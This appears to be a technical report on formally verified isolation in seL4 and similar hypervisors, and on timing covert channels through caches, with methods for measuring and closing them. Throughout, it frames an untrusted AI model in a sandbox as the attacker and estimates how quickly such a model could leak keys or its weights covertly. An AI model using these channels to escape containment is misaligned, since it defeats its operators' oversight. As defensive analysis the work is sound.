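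Clarkson and Schneider showed that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that still hold after any of a system's runs are removed, since settling an open choice only removes runs. All 2-safety properties qualify, because removing runs can't create a bad pair. One of them is observational determinism, which requires that two runs that start out the same for Low keep looking the same to Low. Refinement also preserves Goguen and Meseguer's definition if the machine is deterministic and the implementation still accepts every command, because each command sequence then has only one outcome, leaving no choice to settle.

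Versions of noninterference designed for nondeterministic systems tend not to hold once a specification is refined into an implementation. Generalized noninterference, for example, requires that for any two runs there be a third, which combines High's inputs from the first with everything Low saw in the second. The third run prevents Low from inferring High's inputs, but an implementation is free to leave it out. *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) still calls the refinement of information-flow security an "old difficult task" and applies a special solution to it.

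Murray and colleagues proved that refinement preserves both noninfluence and nonleakage, provided the specification leaves open no choice whose outcome a domain could observe. Parts of seL4's existing specification were too vague to meet this condition, so the team had to write a more detailed version of them before they could complete the security proof.

Even when a property survives refinement, it applies to the code only for behaviour the specification can describe. The refinement proof maps each detailed behaviour of the code to an abstract one, and the mapping drops everything else. If the specification of the toy disk mentions results but not ticks, a correct refinement proof shows that the code inherits noninterference for "saved" and "disk full", but High can still signal through the clock.

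## What has been proved about a real kernel?

The most detailed proof is for the seL4 kernel. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues presented what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the code of a general-purpose kernel. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C that implement seL4. Most earlier proofs of this kind covered hand-written models of a kernel, so a mistake in the code could have left the real kernel insecure despite the proof.

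seL4 is a microkernel. It controls the hardware and passes messages between programs, but it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. This keeps it small enough to verify. A security domain (Murray and colleagues call it a partition) can still hold a lot of software, including a modified copy of Linux with all its applications. A sandbox on seL4 could therefore give an AI model a fairly normal place to work.

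The threat model suits an untrusted AI model well. Murray and colleagues assume that after setup, all programs outside the kernel are malicious and work together. The attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system, lacking only the contents of other domains, and may run any instructions and make any kernel call. Less conveniently, Murray and colleagues also assume that the machine has a single processor core, that nobody can physically tamper with it, and that the hardware works correctly.

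### From permissions to permitted flows

seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to some object, such as a page of memory, with the right to use it in certain ways. When the machine starts, one program holds all the authority. It creates the domains, gives each one its capabilities, and then destroys itself. The theorem applies from that moment on.

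The distribution of capabilities determines which flows of information the theorem permits. Suppose domain 1 may send notifications to domain 2, and domain 2 may read a page of domain 1's memory. Domain 1 can learn directly only about itself, while domain 2 can learn directly about both. The policy permits a flow from one domain to another if the first can affect anything the second can learn about directly. Domain 1 can change the page that domain 2 reads, so information may flow from 1 to 2. Domain 2 can't affect anything in domain 1, so no information may flow back. Policies derived in this way may be intransitive.

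This calculation can permit more information flow than an operator intended. In seL4, the sender of one kind of message waits until a receiver is ready, and can learn something about the receiver from the wait. The rules therefore treat any such connection between two domains as two-way. An operator who wants data to enter a sandbox and never leave has to use notifications or read-only shared memory instead.

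### The theorem and its proof

The property that Murray and colleagues proved is a form of nonleakage, which compares two runs that differ only in secret data. In simplified form:

if *s* ~ *t* for the scheduler and for every domain in sources(*n*, *s*, *L*), then *s*ₙ ~ *t*ₙ for *L*

Here *s* and *t* are any two states the machine can reach, and *s*ₙ and *t*ₙ are the states it reaches *n* steps later. ~ means that two states look the same to a given domain. *L* is the observer, and sources(*n*, *s*, *L*) contains *L* and every domain that the policy allows to pass information to *L* within those *n* steps, directly or through other domains. If the policy gives an AI model's domain no route to *L*, that domain is not in the set, so its contents can differ in any way between *s* and *t*, and *s*ₙ and *t*ₙ must still look the same to *L*.

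In this proof, nonleakage hides a model's choices as well as its secrets. A program is part of its domain's memory, so *s* and *t* can contain different programs as well as different data. The theorem doesn't hide how many turns each domain has had, because the schedule is fixed and every domain is allowed access to that count.

The proof uses an unwinding condition, which reduces the claim to one about single steps. A step is everything a domain does between two ticks of the kernel's timer. If the policy doesn't let the running domain send information to *L*, then *L* stays unchanged, because an earlier theorem shows that programs on seL4 can change only what their capabilities allow. If the policy allows the flow, the kernel must still reveal nothing beyond what the policy permits.

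Notifications were among the hardest cases. To deliver one, the kernel has to look at the receiver's state, and the sender must not learn anything from this. Murray and colleagues had to show that the sender sees the same result whatever that state is. They also had to show that a switch between domains leaves nothing behind in the processor's registers, or in a page of memory that the kernel reuses for whichever thread is running.

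All of this reasoning is about seL4's abstract specification, which is 4,970 lines long and written in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. An earlier refinement proof, first completed in 2009, connects the specification to the C code. Because refinement preserves this form of nonleakage, the result also holds for the C code.

### What had to change

The original seL4 could not have satisfied the theorem because, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security*, its scheduler "leaked information via its scheduling decisions". The scheduler chose what to run by priority, which presumably allowed the kind of signalling that Gligor described for two programs sharing a processor.

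The replacement scheduler cycles through the domains in a fixed order and gives each a fixed time slice. Priorities matter only within a domain. If a domain has nothing to do, the processor stays idle until the slice ends, because giving the time to another domain would reveal that the first one was idle. The only other change to the C code was a small one to simplify the verification.

The guarantee depends on how the operator uses that scheduler. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that confidentiality holds between the scheduler's domains, not between arbitrary threads, so the guarantee doesn't cover leaks between two AI models that share a domain. The schedule was once a file compiled into the kernel, but since the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* (2026), developers set it at run time from their own initialisation code. This is more convenient, but the operator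 now also has to keep untrusted programs from changing it.

Other problems led to restrictions on how people may configure the kernel:

- The kernel doesn't isolate one domain's device interrupts from another's. The setup program must therefore turn off every interrupt except the timer, and drivers have to check their devices repeatedly to see whether anything has happened.
- seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a domain that deletes its own capability might find out whether another domain still holds one. To prevent this, the setup program puts a spare copy of every capability that crosses a domain boundary where no domain can reach it. Communication paths between domains then become permanent.
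- Domains can't pass capabilities to each other, because this could give a domain more authority than the policy allows.
- Devices may not use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor. This is a serious restriction for AI work, since graphics processors normally depend on it.

The deletion problem surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Nobody had explicitly considered that deleting a capability could carry a signal, and they found the problem because an attempted proof failed. A proof attempt can expose channels that nobody thought to look for, which is an advantage over searching by hand, at least for channels inside the kernel.

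The specification also had to become more precise so that refinement would preserve nonleakage. In several places, it had left open a choice whose result programs could see, and the C code made that choice using details of the kernel's memory that the specification didn't mention. This might have been a storage channel. No program can see the results of the choices that remain open, such as part of the kernel's internal numbering of address spaces.

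The project took 21 months and about 51 person-months of work, of which roughly 26 went into the security proof, 23 into removing the open choices, and 2 into the scheduler. The proof is 27,756 lines long. The work was a small addition to the 25 person-years that the original proof of correct behaviour took, and it has to be done only once for each processor architecture. An operator using seL4 would mostly need to check that their system meets the proof's assumptions.

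### The assumptions

Murray and colleagues assumed in their proof that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work has removed some of these assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe an automatic tool that checks whether the compiled kernel does what the C code means, so developers who use it no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that currently remain. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, confirms that the verification still covers only a single core.

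| Assumption in 2013 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker translate the C code correctly | No longer needed where the tool checks the compiled kernel |
| About 450 lines of assembly code are correct | Remains, with about 340 lines on Arm |
| The hardware behaves as the proof describes | Remains |
| The kernel manages caches and address-translation buffers correctly | Remains |
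| The boot code leaves the kernel in a valid state | Remains, with about 1,200 lines outside the proof |
| Devices don't use direct memory access | Remains, unless developers verify the drivers |
| The machine runs on one core | Remains |
| The setup program configured the domains correctly | A verified setup tool covers this in some configurations |

The seL4 Foundation also points out a less obvious weakness in the proof. The kernel controls the address-translation hardware that its own memory accesses depend on. The proof handles this by checking a set of conditions, but people chose those conditions, and the proof assistant can't check that the set is complete.

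These assumptions have failed in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a fault in how the kernel handled a processor register called PAR_EL1 when it switched between threads. A precisely timed write by one thread could change the value that another thread later read. The fault affected verified Arm configurations because the proof assumes that this part of switching is correct. The release notes rate it as a medium-severity integrity problem, but a storage channel also relies on a value that one program can change and another can read. Only threads running with the privileges of a guest operating system could exploit the fault. A model that controls its whole virtual machine might have those privileges.

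Murray and colleagues had warned of almost this situation in 2013. If somebody moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them, they wrote, the proof might still hold "despite the presence of an obvious covert storage channel".

The verified code has a much better record. The seL4 Foundation reports no defects in its functional correctness since 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including boot code and code that relies on assumptions about the hardware. This is the Foundation's account of its own product, but the published list of security faults makes it more believable. For the following release, 17.0.0, developers audited the code that the proofs leave out, which is also where an attacker would do well to look. In *seL4 News*, the Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

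### Storage channels and logical time

If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out storage channels through everything the specification describes, including the memory that programs can use, the registers, the interrupt settings and the kernel's own records. It also covers details of the kernel's memory that the specification omits, because any such detail that affected what a program saw would have shown up in the specification as an open choice. The proof would fail for a kernel with a leak like the toy machine's disk-quota leak.

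The theorem doesn't cover hardware state that the formal description omits. Caches, for example, can carry a signal even when the receiving program has no clock. If a program can reach the same memory through two addresses, one cached and one uncached, the two may return different values. Researchers showed that this mismatch could invalidate the security proof of another small hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines), because its hardware model had no caches. The seL4 proof assumes that the kernel manages caches correctly.

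The proof models time only as logical time, a count of timer ticks that every domain is allowed to know. It establishes little about how long anything takes between ticks, and Murray and colleagues state that timing channels exist in seL4.

One timing channel comes from the new scheduler. The kernel turns off interrupts while it handles a system call, so a domain that makes a long call just before its slice ends can delay the switch. The next domain then starts late and can measure the delay with a precise clock. The formal description omits this delay and records only that the two domains ran in the right order. Murray and colleagues suggested refusing kernel services near the end of a slice, but left the choice to whoever deploys the system because doing so reduces performance. Shared caches provide another channel, and the theorem doesn't limit how fast either channel can leak data.

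### Other verified kernels and hypervisors

Other projects have proved similar properties, but "formally verified" can mean quite different things. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial real-time operating system, has a machine-checked information-flow proof. According to Murray and colleagues, the proof applies to a detailed handwritten model, and a careful but informal argument connects that model to the code. The AAMP7 microprocessor has a simple separation kernel built into the hardware, and its proof also relies on people comparing a model with the real microcode. If either comparison contains a mistake, or the code later changes, the proof could be correct but not apply to the real system.

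The closest recent comparison for cloud computing is the Nitro Isolation Engine from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS describes it as a small Rust program that sits beneath the Nitro Hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The design protects customers' virtual machines from the hypervisor as well as from each other, so the much larger hypervisor doesn't have to be trusted to isolate them.

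AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine*, which announced the proofs, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL. A later presentation (AWS 2026) puts the figure at 330,000. The proofs cover correct behaviour and confidentiality on servers that use AWS's Graviton5 processor, which makes the engine more relevant than seL4 to a company that wants to rent ordinary cloud servers for its sandboxes.

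According to the presentation, there is "No unauthorized information flow between VMs". PLDI's *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) describes the property behind this claim as "noninterference-style", keeping a virtual machine's state secret relative to a defined observer. The strength of the guarantee depends on what that observer can see. If the observer can't measure time, a real virtual machine could still learn something from timing that the theorem does not cover. AWS says in the announcement that some of its results depend on its modelling assumptions being accurate, and the same must be true of confidentiality.

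AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* also calls the engine "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". The claim is defensible if it means the first in a major commercial cloud, but only the isolation engine is verified, not the whole hypervisor. Researchers had also already proved confidentiality and integrity for a lightly modified version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Their proof covered machines with several processors, which the seL4 proof does not.

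### The state of the seL4 proofs in 2026

The confidentiality proof now covers three processor architectures. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists it for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, each on a specific board. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the verification company Proofcraft completed it for 64-bit Arm in 2026. The 64-bit Arm proof is the most useful of the three for AI sandboxes, because the verified configuration can run virtual machines and many recent cloud servers use 64-bit Arm processors. But the proof applies to a particular configuration of the kernel, so it doesn't automatically cover any given Arm server.

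On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, seL4 has a proof of functional correctness but no confidentiality proof. The verified version also leaves out support for virtual machines. Version 16.0.0 fixed a fault in that unverified part, which let a malicious guest run its own code inside the kernel if the program managing the virtual machine cooperated. An operator could still use seL4 to run sandboxes on these processors, but without a proof of confidentiality.

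The restriction to one core may be the biggest practical obstacle, since server processors have many. seL4's ordinary multicore version doesn't support the domain scheduler, so an operator can't set up the fixed schedule that the confidentiality proof requires. Heiser reports that work is under way to verify a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. But the cores would still share the memory bus, which can carry a covert channel even if the code is correct.

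No verified configuration of seL4 includes the hardware that restricts devices' access to memory. The newer version of seL4 for real-time systems now has a proof of functional correctness on RISC-V, but no confidentiality proof yet. Neutrality, a company that joined the seL4 Foundation in 2026, is building a cloud platform on seL4 that it hopes will come with a proof of isolation between customers.

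### The kernel and its manual

There is also no formal proof that seL4's system calls behave as its reference manual describes, as Sison points out in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The C code matches the abstract specification, but programmers writing software to run on the kernel read the manual, which is in English.

The difficulty is greatest for calls that wait. When a program calls Recv to receive a signal and none is ready, the kernel suspends the program. The kernel may then handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts before another program sends the signal and the first one resumes. The programmer sees a single call with a simple description, but the specification describes a long series of separate entries into the kernel. A proof has to show that the unrelated entries changed nothing the caller relies on.

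Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had done this for a call that waits on another program. The nearest case was in CertiKOS, another verified kernel, where the call waited for input or output. Proofs for some initial seL4 cases are almost complete.

The confidentiality theorem holds for any program, including one whose author misunderstood the manual, so this gap doesn't weaken it. The gap does matter for programs an operator has to trust. For example, an operator who puts a filter between a sandbox and the network will want a proof that the filter blocks what it should, and that proof has to start from what Recv and the other calls do. When an earlier project verified part of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, it assumed that the calls behaved as expected.

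## How does shared hardware leak through timing, and how is the leak measured?

Two programs on seL4 can signal to each other without sharing memory, because they run on the same processor. As Sison (2026) points out in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, merely accessing memory changes microarchitectural state, which affects how long later accesses take.

### How a cache carries a signal

A processor can read data quickly if the data is already in a cache. If it isn't, the processor has to fetch it from main memory, which takes much longer.

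A cache consists of lines, small blocks that typically hold 32 or 64 bytes. The cache is much smaller than main memory, so many addresses share the same lines. When there is no room for new data, the processor evicts older data.

Suppose the receiver fills the cache with its own data, and then the sender takes a turn on the processor. When the sender reads its own memory, it pushes the receiver's data out of the cache, so the more the sender reads, the longer the receiver takes to read its data again. The kernel's access rules don't prevent this, because the sender never touches the receiver's memory. By varying how much it reads, the sender can convey several bits in one turn.

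The receiver needs some way to notice the delay. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) measured cache channels on seL4 using Wray's definition, under which a timing channel exists when the receiver has two clocks and the sender controls their relative rates. A clock can be any series of events, so a program can always use its own progress as one by counting the reads it has completed. In the cache experiment, the other clock was seL4's scheduler, which switched programs every millisecond on most of the machines. The receiver counted how many cache lines it could touch in a time slice, without having to ask for the time.

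### What programs share

In *Towards Provable Timing-Channel Prevention*, Heiser, Murray and Klein distinguish hardware that keeps some record of past activity from hardware that only has limited bandwidth. Programs that take turns can send a signal through the record, but sending one through limited bandwidth requires both programs to run at the same time.

| Hardware | What it does | Shared over time? | Shared at the same moment? |
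|---|---|---|---|
| First-level caches | Hold the data and instructions a core used most recently | Yes | Only by programs running together on one core |
| Address-translation buffers | Store recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones | Yes | Only by programs running together on one core |
| Branch predictors | Record which way a program's recent choices went, to guess the next ones | Yes | Only by programs running together on one core |
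| Last-level cache | Holds data for all the cores | Yes | Yes, by programs on different cores |
| Memory bus | Carries data between the processor and main memory | No | Yes, by programs on different cores |

Programs run together on one core if the processor supports hyperthreading, which lets a core work on two or more programs at once.

seL4's fixed schedule does not close the channels that programs share over time. It hides whether the previous domain was busy, but the next domain still starts with whatever that domain left in the caches and predictors.

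The kernel is a shared resource too. Ge and colleagues divided a processor's cache so that the sender's and receiver's own data stayed in separate parts, but both programs still used the same copy of seL4. The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing. Each call brought different parts of the kernel's code and data into the cache, and the receiver could detect the difference. On an Intel Core i7-4700, this channel carried 395 bits per second. Correct kernel code doesn't prevent the leak, because the signal comes from where that code sits in the cache.

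### Finding channels with a shared resource matrix

An operator also needs a way to look for channels that researchers don't already know about. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) proposes a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation that programs can perform. An R in a cell means the operation references the attribute, so the operation's result may depend on it. An M means the operation modifies the attribute. An attribute can carry a signal only if its row contains both letters, because one program has to change the attribute and another has to sense the change.

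This small matrix uses part of Kemmerer's example, a system where programs open files to read them and lock files to write them. A program can lock a file only if no program has it open.

| Attribute | Open | Close | Lock | Check lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which programs have the file open | R, M | R, M | R | (R) |
| Whether the file is locked | R | (R) | R, M | R |

The letters in parentheses are indirect references. "Check lock" reads only whether the file is locked. But "lock" succeeds only if nobody has the file open, so the result of "check lock" can also reveal something about who has it open. The analyst keeps adding indirect references until there are no more.

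The first row contains a channel. Suppose the sender may only read the file and the receiver may only write it, so the access rules don't let the sender pass anything to the receiver. The sender opens the file to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0. The receiver then tries to lock the file and checks whether the lock succeeded.

Many entries are harmless, because the two programs may already have a permitted way to communicate or the receiver may learn only about its own actions. In Kemmerer's full example, five attributes had both letters but only two were potential storage channels. The matrix organises the search, but deciding which entries matter still takes what Kemmerer calls "imagination and insight".

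For a timing channel, the analyst also asks whether both programs have a clock and whether the sender can change how long the receiver takes. Kemmerer notes that every shared processor has at least one attribute to check, its response time, but UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels* says the matrix works for storage channels and not for timing channels. The method can probably handle a cache if the analyst adds a row for the cache's contents, since nearly every operation would both modify and reference them. An analyst who takes the rows only from a kernel's specification will miss the cache.

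Kemmerer claims only that the matrix increases confidence that a search is complete. The method assumes that only one program is active at a time, so it would need changes to cover the memory bus.

### From existence to speed

After analysts find a channel, they must determine its bandwidth, according to UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026). Kemmerer reports that analysts used the shared resource matrix to find channels in the design of a secure network device. Before allowing for noise, the fastest channel could carry 5,000 bits per second and a typical one could carry 20. The designers then blocked the channels or slowed them down.

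A calculation is sometimes enough to bound the leak. Kemmerer considered two programs that take turns on a processor, where each switch takes 1 millisecond. The sender conveys an *n*-bit number by running for that number of microseconds. If we allow 2ⁿ microseconds for every message, the channel carries *n* bits every 1,000 + 2ⁿ microseconds. Sending one bit at a time gives 998 bits per second. Eight bits at a time gives 6,369, which is the best rate, and sixteen gives about 240 because each message takes much longer. These are upper bounds for a machine with no noise and no other programs running.

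Cache channels are much harder to calculate because their speed depends on details that manufacturers often don't document. Researchers therefore measure them. They write both the sender and the receiver, have the sender repeat each of its possible signals (its symbols) many times, and record what the receiver observes. The results form a channel matrix, which gives the probability of each observation for each symbol. Here is an invented example in which the sender leaves the cache alone to send a 0 and fills it to send a 1:

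| Symbol | Receiver's reads are fast | Receiver's reads are slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one observation reveals about the symbol. If the rows were identical, it would be zero and the receiver would learn nothing. In this example, assuming the sender uses both symbols equally often, it would be 1 bit with no errors and is about 0.53 bits with 10% errors.

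The channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, is

*C* = *R*(1 − *H*(*p*))

where *R* is the number of symbols per second, *p* is the probability of an error, and

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H*(*p*) is the information lost to errors, in bits per symbol. The formula assumes that both symbols are equally likely to go wrong and that one error doesn't affect the next. At 100 symbols per second and 10% errors, *H*(*p*) is about 0.47, so the capacity is about 53 bits per second. A sender can approach this rate with a good error-correcting code.

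Noise slows the channel but doesn't close it. With 40% errors, the capacity is still about 3 bits per second, and it reaches zero only at 50%, when the receiver can do no better than guess. Cock and colleagues could still detect a signal when they timed an encryption server in Sydney from a machine in Oregon, 12,000 kilometres away. From a single observation, they could tell which of two packets the server had received with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

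### Measured rates

Real channel matrices can be very large. On Samsung's Exynos4412, an Arm processor from 2012, Cock and colleagues used 32,768 symbols, one for each number of cache lines the sender could evict. Each observation conveyed about 7 bits and took three 1-millisecond time slices, so the channel carried about 2,400 bits per second over 333 observations. Without defences, the rates on the six processors they tested ranged from 1,400 bits per second on a Freescale i.MX31 from 2005 to 3,000 on an Intel E6550 from 2007. In every case the sender and receiver took turns on one core under seL4.

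Ge and colleagues measured the leak through individual parts of two processors, a 3.4 GHz Intel Core i7-4700 and a 0.8 GHz Arm Cortex A9. The programs again took turns on one core under seL4, with no defences against timing channels. The table gives the mutual information in bits per observation.

| Hardware | Intel Core i7-4700 | Arm Cortex A9 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4.0 | 2.0 |
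| First-level instruction cache | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Address-translation buffer | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Branch target buffer (where recent branches led) | 1.5 | 0.0075 |
| Branch history buffer (whether the program took them) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2.7 | 1.9 |

These numbers are not speeds, because an observation takes longer for some parts than for others. They are also calculated for a sender that uses all its symbols equally often, and one that favoured the clearest symbols might leak more.

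Ge and colleagues also reproduced an attack through the last-level cache, with the attacker and victim on separate cores of the Intel processor. The victim was decrypting a file with the encryption program GnuPG. The attacker watched one part of the cache to detect each squaring step in the decryption, and the intervals between these steps encoded the secret key. A program leaking data deliberately should find this cache at least as easy to use.

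All these processors are more than ten years old, and the rates would be different on a current server. The rates also depend on how the two programs share the machine. The cache channel that researchers built on Amazon's cloud in 2017 carried more than 45 kilobytes per second, at least 120 times the fastest rate in Cock and colleagues' cache tests without defences. One likely reason is that programs on separate cores don't have to take turns running.

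### Testing for no leak

A small measured leak is hard to interpret because a closed channel can also appear to leak. With a limited number of observations, random variation makes the symbols look slightly different even when the receiver can't tell them apart.

Ge and colleagues estimate how much mutual information chance alone would produce by randomly reassigning the observations to symbols, which destroys any real connection between them, and recalculating the mutual information. They do this 100 times. If the original result lies above the 95% confidence interval for zero leakage, they conclude that there is a leak. If not, the data contain no evidence of a leak, but one too small to detect could still exist.

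They call a channel closed or negligible if it leaks less than about 1 millibit (a thousandth of a bit) per observation, but that threshold may be too high for a small secret. After they gave each domain its own copy of the kernel, the 395-bit-per-second channel shrank to 0.6 millibits per observation, still above the 0.1 millibits that chance could explain. At 500 observations per second, that would be 0.3 bits per second. If that estimate is right and the sender uses an efficient code, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 14 minutes.

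Detecting slower channels takes much more data. Cock and colleagues estimated that they would need 32,000 observations of each symbol to detect a channel of 10 bits per second on the Exynos4412. One of their matrices for that processor had already taken 200 hours to measure. Rare events are even harder to detect. They calculated that only about one experiment in 100 would reveal a symbol that behaved differently once in a million times.

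A measured rate also applies only to the receiver that the researchers built. On a Texas Instruments AM3358, Cock and colleagues divided the cache between the two programs and measured a remaining leak of 5 bits per second. When they looked at the processor's cycle counter instead, they measured 2,900 bits per second. The sender could shift an interruption by a few cycles, which determined whether a loop in the receiver ended immediately or ran for another full time slice. Published rates are therefore best treated as lower bounds on what a capable model might achieve, since it could try many receivers.

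### What rate is tolerable?

At 53 bits per second, the rate in the worked example, a 256-bit key takes about 5 seconds to leak. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would take about 4,800 years. An operator might reasonably tolerate this channel if the weights were the only secret the model could access, but not if it could also access a key.

The weights are less safe on a fast channel. At the 45 kilobytes per second of the 2017 channel, a terabyte would take between eight and nine months. A hundred pairs of programs that each sent a different part at that speed would need less than three days. (The weights wouldn't normally be in the sandbox, so the model would first have to get hold of them.)

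The best-known official limits come from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for rating the security of computer systems. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* uses these thresholds:

- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it.
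- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 1 bit every 10 seconds, the system should, where possible, let administrators audit the use of the channel.

The thresholds were for systems that held classified or sensitive information at several levels. They gave developers an idea of how much leakage was too much, since slowing a channel often slows legitimate users too and removing every channel could be very expensive. They no longer have official force. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the collection that includes the Orange Book, as withdrawn since January 2000.

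Every undefended cache channel that Cock and colleagues measured was at least 14 times faster than the "high" threshold. Even meeting the lower thresholds would not protect a 256-bit key, because it would leak in just over four minutes at 1 bit per second and in about 43 minutes at 1 bit every 10 seconds. The thresholds make more sense for large collections of documents, which would take years to leak at those speeds.

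An operator can instead calculate the tolerable leak rate from the size of the secret. If a model runs for a day with access to a 256-bit key, the channel must carry less than 0.003 bits per second to keep the whole key from leaking, and a rate just below that would still leak most of it. In their best case, Cock and colleagues could not rule out channels slower than about 0.1 bits per second, which is more than 30 times the limit for this key. To protect a secret this small, the operator would have to keep it out of the sandbox or remove the channel.

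## Can an operating system close timing channels?

An operating system can close most timing channels between programs that take turns on a core, if the processor lets it divide or reset everything those programs share. Ge and colleagues built such a defence, which they called time protection, into an experimental version of seL4. It requires each piece of microarchitectural state either to belong to one security domain alone or to return to a fixed condition before the next domain runs. The Intel and Arm processors they tested didn't fully allow this, but a research processor with one extra instruction came much closer.

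The kernel applies time protection to every program, whether or not the program cooperates. Cryptographers often instead write code whose running time doesn't depend on secret data. That helps a program avoid accidental leaks through side channels, but a model trying to leak data would not write its code that way.

### Dividing the cache by colour

Time protection divides the last-level cache between domains. Emptying the cache at every switch would be slow, and it wouldn't stop a program on another core from using the cache at the same time. The operating system has to divide an ordinary cache indirectly, by choosing which physical memory each domain gets, because the physical address of data limits where in the cache it can go.

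Sethu (2025), in *A Usable System Model for Time Protection*, gives the example of a cache with four sets, which are groups of slots. Each address can go into only one set, and the cache chooses it using bits 11 and 12 of the address, counting from 0 on the right. The operating system hands out memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so bits 0 to 11 give the position within a page, and the bits from 12 upwards give the page number. Bit 12 is therefore part of the page number and also helps choose the set.

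| Page number | Bit 12 | Possible values of bits 12 and 11 | Cache sets the page can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 00 or 01 | 0 and 1 |
| Odd | 1 | 10 or 11 | 2 and 3 |

If one domain gets only even-numbered pages and another gets only odd-numbered ones, neither can push the other's data out of the cache, because their pages map to different groups of sets. Engineers call each group a colour. A cache of size *S*, with *w* slots in each set and pages of size *P*, has *S*/(*wP*) colours. The second-level cache on Ge and colleagues' Intel processor holds 256 KiB and has 8 slots per set, so with 4 KiB pages it has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours.

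Without colouring, a program can monitor the last-level cache from another core, as in the attack on GnuPG. When Ge and colleagues repeated that attack with colouring, the attacker could no longer detect any of the victim's cache activity. But colouring prevents domains from sharing any pages, even read-only ones that hold common program code, so each domain may need its own copy of that code.

### A separate kernel for each domain

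In seL4, programs must supply the memory for the records the kernel keeps about them, so colouring the programs' memory also colours most of the kernel's data. But it doesn't colour the kernel's code and global data, so the 395-bit-per-second channel through seL4's system calls stayed open.

Ge and colleagues added a kernel-cloning operation to close this timing channel. It copies the code, the stack and nearly all the global data into memory that the caller provides. The setup program sorts the free memory by cache colour and clones a kernel for each domain. On Arm, a similar channel had leaked 20 millibits per observation, and the measured leak fell to zero with cloning.

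The clones still share a few records, such as the scheduler's queues and the table of interrupts. A domain could learn something from whether the previous domain had left these records in the cache. The kernel reads all of them at every switch, so they should be in the cache either way. Sethu reports that this method proved insufficient in later work on a RISC-V processor. A newer version of the system keeps the remaining shared records in a small separate memory whose contents never enter the last-level cache.

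### Resetting the core at each switch

Colouring doesn't work for the first-level caches, the address-translation buffers or the branch predictors. They are small, and the slot they use generally depends on the program's own address, which the operating system doesn't control. The kernel has to flush them (clear their contents) whenever it switches domains. Otherwise, the next domain can read a signal from what the previous one left behind.

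The Arm processor had instructions for flushing these parts. The Intel processor had an instruction that emptied every level of cache, which took up to about 520 microseconds, but none for the first level alone. Ge and colleagues imitated a first-level flush in software. Their kernel filled the data cache by reading through a buffer of the same size, and filled the instruction cache by following a long chain of jumps. This took at most about 27 microseconds, but it depends on assumptions about the order in which the processor evicts data, which Intel doesn't document.

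Flushing also creates a new channel. When a program changes some data, the new version may exist only in the cache, so the processor has to write it to memory before clearing the cache. The more data the sender has changed, the longer the flush takes and the later the receiver starts. On Arm, this delay carried 1.4 bits per observation.

The kernel hides the delay by padding, or waiting until a fixed time has passed since the timer interrupt that ended the previous slice. Ge and colleagues padded each switch to 58.8 microseconds on Intel and 62.5 on Arm, and found no leak beyond what chance could explain. In principle, a long enough wait could also hide the delay a domain causes by making a long system call just before its slice ends.

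The last mechanism deals with interrupts. A sender can set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn, which makes the processor stop the receiver and run the kernel. In one test, the receiver should have run undisturbed for 10 milliseconds, but the sender's timer interrupted it after about half a millisecond on average. Time protection assigns each interrupt to a domain and turns it off while other domains run. With time protection on, the receiver ran for the full 10 milliseconds every time.

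Assigning interrupts is also less restrictive than having the setup program turn off all device interrupts, as the existing confidentiality proof for seL4 requires. But the kernel doesn't check the assignments, so the setup program has to get them right.

### Measurements on Intel and Arm

This table shows the leak that Ge and colleagues measured in each channel with time protection, in millibits per observation. The number in parentheses is the largest measured leak that chance alone could explain. Without protection, all but one of these channels leaked between 300 and 4,000 millibits per observation.

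| Hardware | Intel Core i7-4700 | Arm Cortex A9 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 0.6 (0.6) | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 0.8 (0.5) | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Address-translation buffer | 16.8 (23.9) | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target buffer | 0.4 (0.4) | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history buffer | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (54.4) |
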